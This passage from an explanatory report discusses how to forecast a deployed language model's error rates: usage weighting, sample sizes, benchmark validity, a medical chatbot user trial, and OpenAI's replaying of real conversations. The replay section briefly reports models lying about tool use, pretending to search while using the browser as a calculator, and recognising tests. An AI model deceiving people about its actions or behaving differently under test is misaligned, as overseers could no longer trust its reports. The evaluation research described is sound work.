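An average also gives little weight to rare errors, however serious they are. Suppose that one message in 1,000 to a pharmacy's chat model asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the model gets 20% of these wrong. These errors add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall error rate. The pharmacy could weight each error by its severity before averaging, but people may disagree about how severe a harmful answer is. It is simpler to set a separate limit for that cell, such as an error rate below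 1%.

Confirming that the model meets such a limit takes more tests than many benchmark cells contain. Kaur calculates how many tests are needed for harmful requests, and the same arithmetic applies here. If the true error rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent tests is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. For a limit of 0.1%, the tester would need 2,995 tests without an error.

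A smaller test without errors may hardly change what one should believe. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, p and half of p. The likelihood ratio,

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ,

shows how much a clean result on n tests should shift the odds towards the lower rate. With 520 tests and p = 0.1%, it is 0.77. Someone who had considered the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 43%. With p = 1%, the same clean result would reduce that probability to about 7%. These figures require independent tests, not rewordings of the same question.

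### Where the weights come from

The best source is the company's own record of messages. Before launch, the company may have no such record and must rely on published statistics about other services. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about 1.1 million messages, one per conversation, sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and mid-2025. A language model sorted the messages, so the researchers never read them.

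Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use. In about two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by editing or translating it. Requests for tutoring or teaching accounted for about 10% of all messages and computer programming for only 4.2%.

The mix of tasks differs greatly between services. Coding was the most common use in Anthropic's February 2026 sample of Claude conversations, at 35%, according to The Decoder. If a model got 20% of coding requests wrong, those errors would add 0.8 percentage points to its overall error rate at ChatGPT's share of coding requests and 7 points at Claude's. The two studies define their categories differently, and the Claude sample includes traffic from other companies' software, but these differences would also affect a deployer who borrowed the figures.

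Usage also changes quickly. The work-related share of ChatGPT messages fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to changes in what existing users did, so a company's mix could shift even if its customers stayed the same. Axios reports in *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) that the decline continued through December 2025. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar change on its own chat service in its March Economic Index report, with coursework falling from 19% to 12% of conversations between November and February and personal use rising from 35% to 42%. Changes in prompts over time also affected the small models that Seegmiller and Preum trained.

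These statistics leave out many users. Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who had opted out of sharing data for training, people who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, and all business and education accounts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also covers only consumer plans, and acknowledges that it therefore understates use at work and in education.

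A bigger problem for a robustness forecast is that the usage categories rarely match the cells of a benchmark. "Writing" includes translation, summaries and editing, which would be separate tasks in a benchmark. The input type is usually missing. OpenAI's regularly updated figures show topics by users' age group and by whether their first names are typically masculine or feminine, but they don't show how many messages contain typos. Multimedia accounts for 7.8% of messages, according to a 2026 summary from OpenAI, but that is a category of use, and a person who wants a picture may ask for it in typed text. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) added a label for the output of each conversation, which is closer to a benchmark task but doesn't describe the input.

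Separate totals for tasks and input types would not be enough either. In the invented table at the start, Model A gets wrong 10% of clean sums, 12% of misspelt sums, 8% of clean name extractions and 42% of misspelt name extractions. Suppose that 80% of a company's messages contain sums, 20% ask for names, and 10% of all messages are misspelt.

| Which messages are misspelt | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
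| Only sums | 9.8% |
| The same share of both tasks | 10.4% |
| Only name extractions | 13.0% |

Every row has the same totals, so to choose between them the company has to label both the task and the input type of each message in a sample. A random sample of 1,000 messages would be enough to estimate a 5% cell share to within about 1.4 percentage points.

If a language model assigns the labels, its mistakes matter most in the rare cells. Suppose that 1% of messages belong to a cell, and the model recognises 90% of those but also puts 2% of all other messages there. The cell will appear to hold 2.9% of the traffic, and about two thirds of the messages in it will be mislabelled. People should therefore check a sample from each rare cell.

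### Does a cell measure what its name suggests?

Accurate weights don't help if the score in a cell labelled "reasoning" mostly reflects reading ability or answer format. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim people make from it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 specialists recorded how each paper defined the ability it set out to measure, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

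Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query for a given request, and 28.5% used only artificial tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

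Bean and colleagues show how reusing convenient questions can limit the claims a benchmark supports. Some benchmarks take problems from a maths competition that doesn't allow calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on them doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. Similarly, a low error rate on misspelt exam questions may not apply to misspelt complaints, even though both fit the "misspelt text" cell.

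The reviewers' judgements are uncertain. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. Convergent validity means that benchmarks meant to measure the same ability give related scores across models. Discriminant validity means that those scores are less closely related to scores for other abilities. For robustness, the first check would be whether the same models prove fragile on two separately made typo tests. Testers can't assume this, because typo tests use such different edits. If the two tests agreed no better with each other than with ordinary accuracy scores, the typo cell would probably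 be measuring general skill.

### A trial with real users

A fixed test gives the model a complete question and scores its answer, but a person using the model may leave out an important fact, rephrase the question several times, misunderstand the reply or give up. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's skill remains when people use it. Researchers at Oxford recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios, all involving common conditions and written as if the problem were the participant's own. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

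The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the internet before it answers. The fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group gave 600 responses. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each problem, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

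For comparison, the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models. They also ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient and asked one of the three models for help. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 94.9 | 56.3 |
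| Simulated patient with a model | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| Real person with a model | Below 34.5 | Below 44.2 |

People who used a model chose the right level of care about as often as people who didn't, but the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the group without a model.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the full description, an average drop of about 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

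Part of the first loss came from what people typed. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the first message left out some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. In an extreme case of inconsistency, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A robustness test with paraphrases could detect that kind of failure, but it can't measure how often people will leave out a symptom.

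The second loss happened partly because it was hard to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they were only slightly more accurate than the models. A model that listed fewer conditions and explained which was most likely might help people more, even if it scored no higher on a medical exam.

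Scores on exam questions barely predicted these failures. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model gave a correct answer in the trial.

The simulated patients did not predict the results well either. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical problem, they chose the right level of care either every time or never, while real people varied much more. If one problem was 10 points easier than another for simulated patients, it was only about 2 to 3 points easier for real people, and for two of the three models even that relationship could have been due to chance. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. Tests with simulated users, such as the experiment by Laban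 and colleagues, can still isolate the effect of gradual delivery, but their error rates should not be used to predict those of real users.

The participants were not ill, and someone with real symptoms might describe them better or be too frightened to think clearly. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three. Current models would probably do better when given the full description. Only another trial with people can show whether they also ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly.

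### Replaying real conversations

AI companies can make their tests more realistic by using people's past conversations with earlier models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies. After the release, the researchers grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast from the simulated replies.

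The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It measured how often models misbehaved, for example by lying about their use of tools, and did not measure accuracy or robustness. It is still useful here because it tested whether a rate measured before release predicts the rate in use.

The researchers express the error of a forecast as a factor. If r₁ is the predicted rate and r₂ the real one, the factor is

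max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁).

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

The replayed conversations were better than deliberately difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods could make a prediction, replaying got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts seven times. But for GPT-5.4, replaying was not significantly better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. That assumption was hard to improve on because many of the rates had barely changed.

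The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. The researchers expected the model to use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but later found that it did so in 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A company that tests a model through one system and offers it through another could make the same mistake with a robustness benchmark.

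Real conversations also reduce the risk that a model will recognise a test and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it answered yes for 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones. For six groups of traditional tests, including a set of competition maths problems, the figure was at least 98.9%. Exam-style questions were one of the signs that revealed a test, and many robustness benchmarks consist of them.

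The sample is large but not fully representative. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and every conversation with an attached file. The results therefore don't cover many of the documents and photographs that people send. The researchers also removed identifying information to protect privacy, so the conversations, like WildChat's, are a weak test of name extraction.

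Replaying a single reply leaves out the user's reaction. The earlier messages are fixed, so the user can't rephrase a question after a confusing answer from the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. But they counted faults in single replies, whereas much of the loss in the Oxford trial happened after the model had given a useful reply.

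Rare failures are also hard to find this way. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI considers its method unsuitable for behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends targeted tests for those.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outside researchers could use the method by repeating it with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 3 on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others, probably because WildChat contains little tool use. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own models, and nobody can repeat it without the company's private data.

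Companies can also search real conversations for signs that something went wrong. Researchers at OpenAI had models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for model behavior. Such a search is a good way to find new faults, but the selected conversations can't show how common a fault is overall. The search would also miss users who misunderstood an answer but left satisfied.

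A deployer could adapt replaying to test robustness directly. It would take real messages that contain typos, correct only the typos, and have the model answer both versions several times. The difference in quality would show how much customers' typos harm the answers. Real messages have no answer key, so people would need to grade at least a sample of the answers.

### What a benchmark report should state

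A deployer can reuse a benchmark only if the results are detailed enough to combine with its own usage figures. If the report on the order-enquiry model gave only the 8% average, a company could not work out whether its own rate was 5% or 11%. The table lists what a report should include.

| What to state | What a deployer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The intended claim, and the tasks, languages and input types it leaves out | Work out what share of its own messages is untested |
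| How the tester chose the questions, with examples from each cell | Judge whether they resemble its customers' messages |
| The strength of each edit, such as the share of words with a typo | Compare it with the typos in its own messages |
| For each cell, the number of independent questions, the baseline, the losses and gains, and an interval | Apply its own weights and calculate the uncertainty |
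| The result for each question, with its task and input type | Merge or split cells to match its own categories |
| The model's version, the date, the full prompt, the reasoning setting and any tools | Run the model in the same way, or allow for the differences |
| The scoring rule, the share of unreadable answers, and the results of a human check | Tell errors by the model from errors by the scorer |
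| The results of rerunning the unchanged questions | See how many flips would have occurred anyway |
| Whether real people, simulated users or nobody took part | Decide whether it needs a trial with its own users |

Bean and colleagues turned their review into a checklist for people who make benchmarks. They suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item skipped. They also recommend analysing errors to see whether models fail because they lack the ability being tested or for another reason, such as a strict answer format. If a benchmark reuses older questions, its report should explain what changed and compare the results with those on the original.

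Publishing every question would make the report easier to check but would also increase the risk of contamination. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private for later tests. The tester can still identify each private question by number and publish its result, task and input type, so that a deployer can apply its own weights.

A report that includes a forecast should list the error rates and usage shares separately, with a date for each. The company can then update the shares when customers start using the model differently, without repeating the tests. If the developer changes the model, the company needs new error rates but can keep the shares until its customers' habits change.
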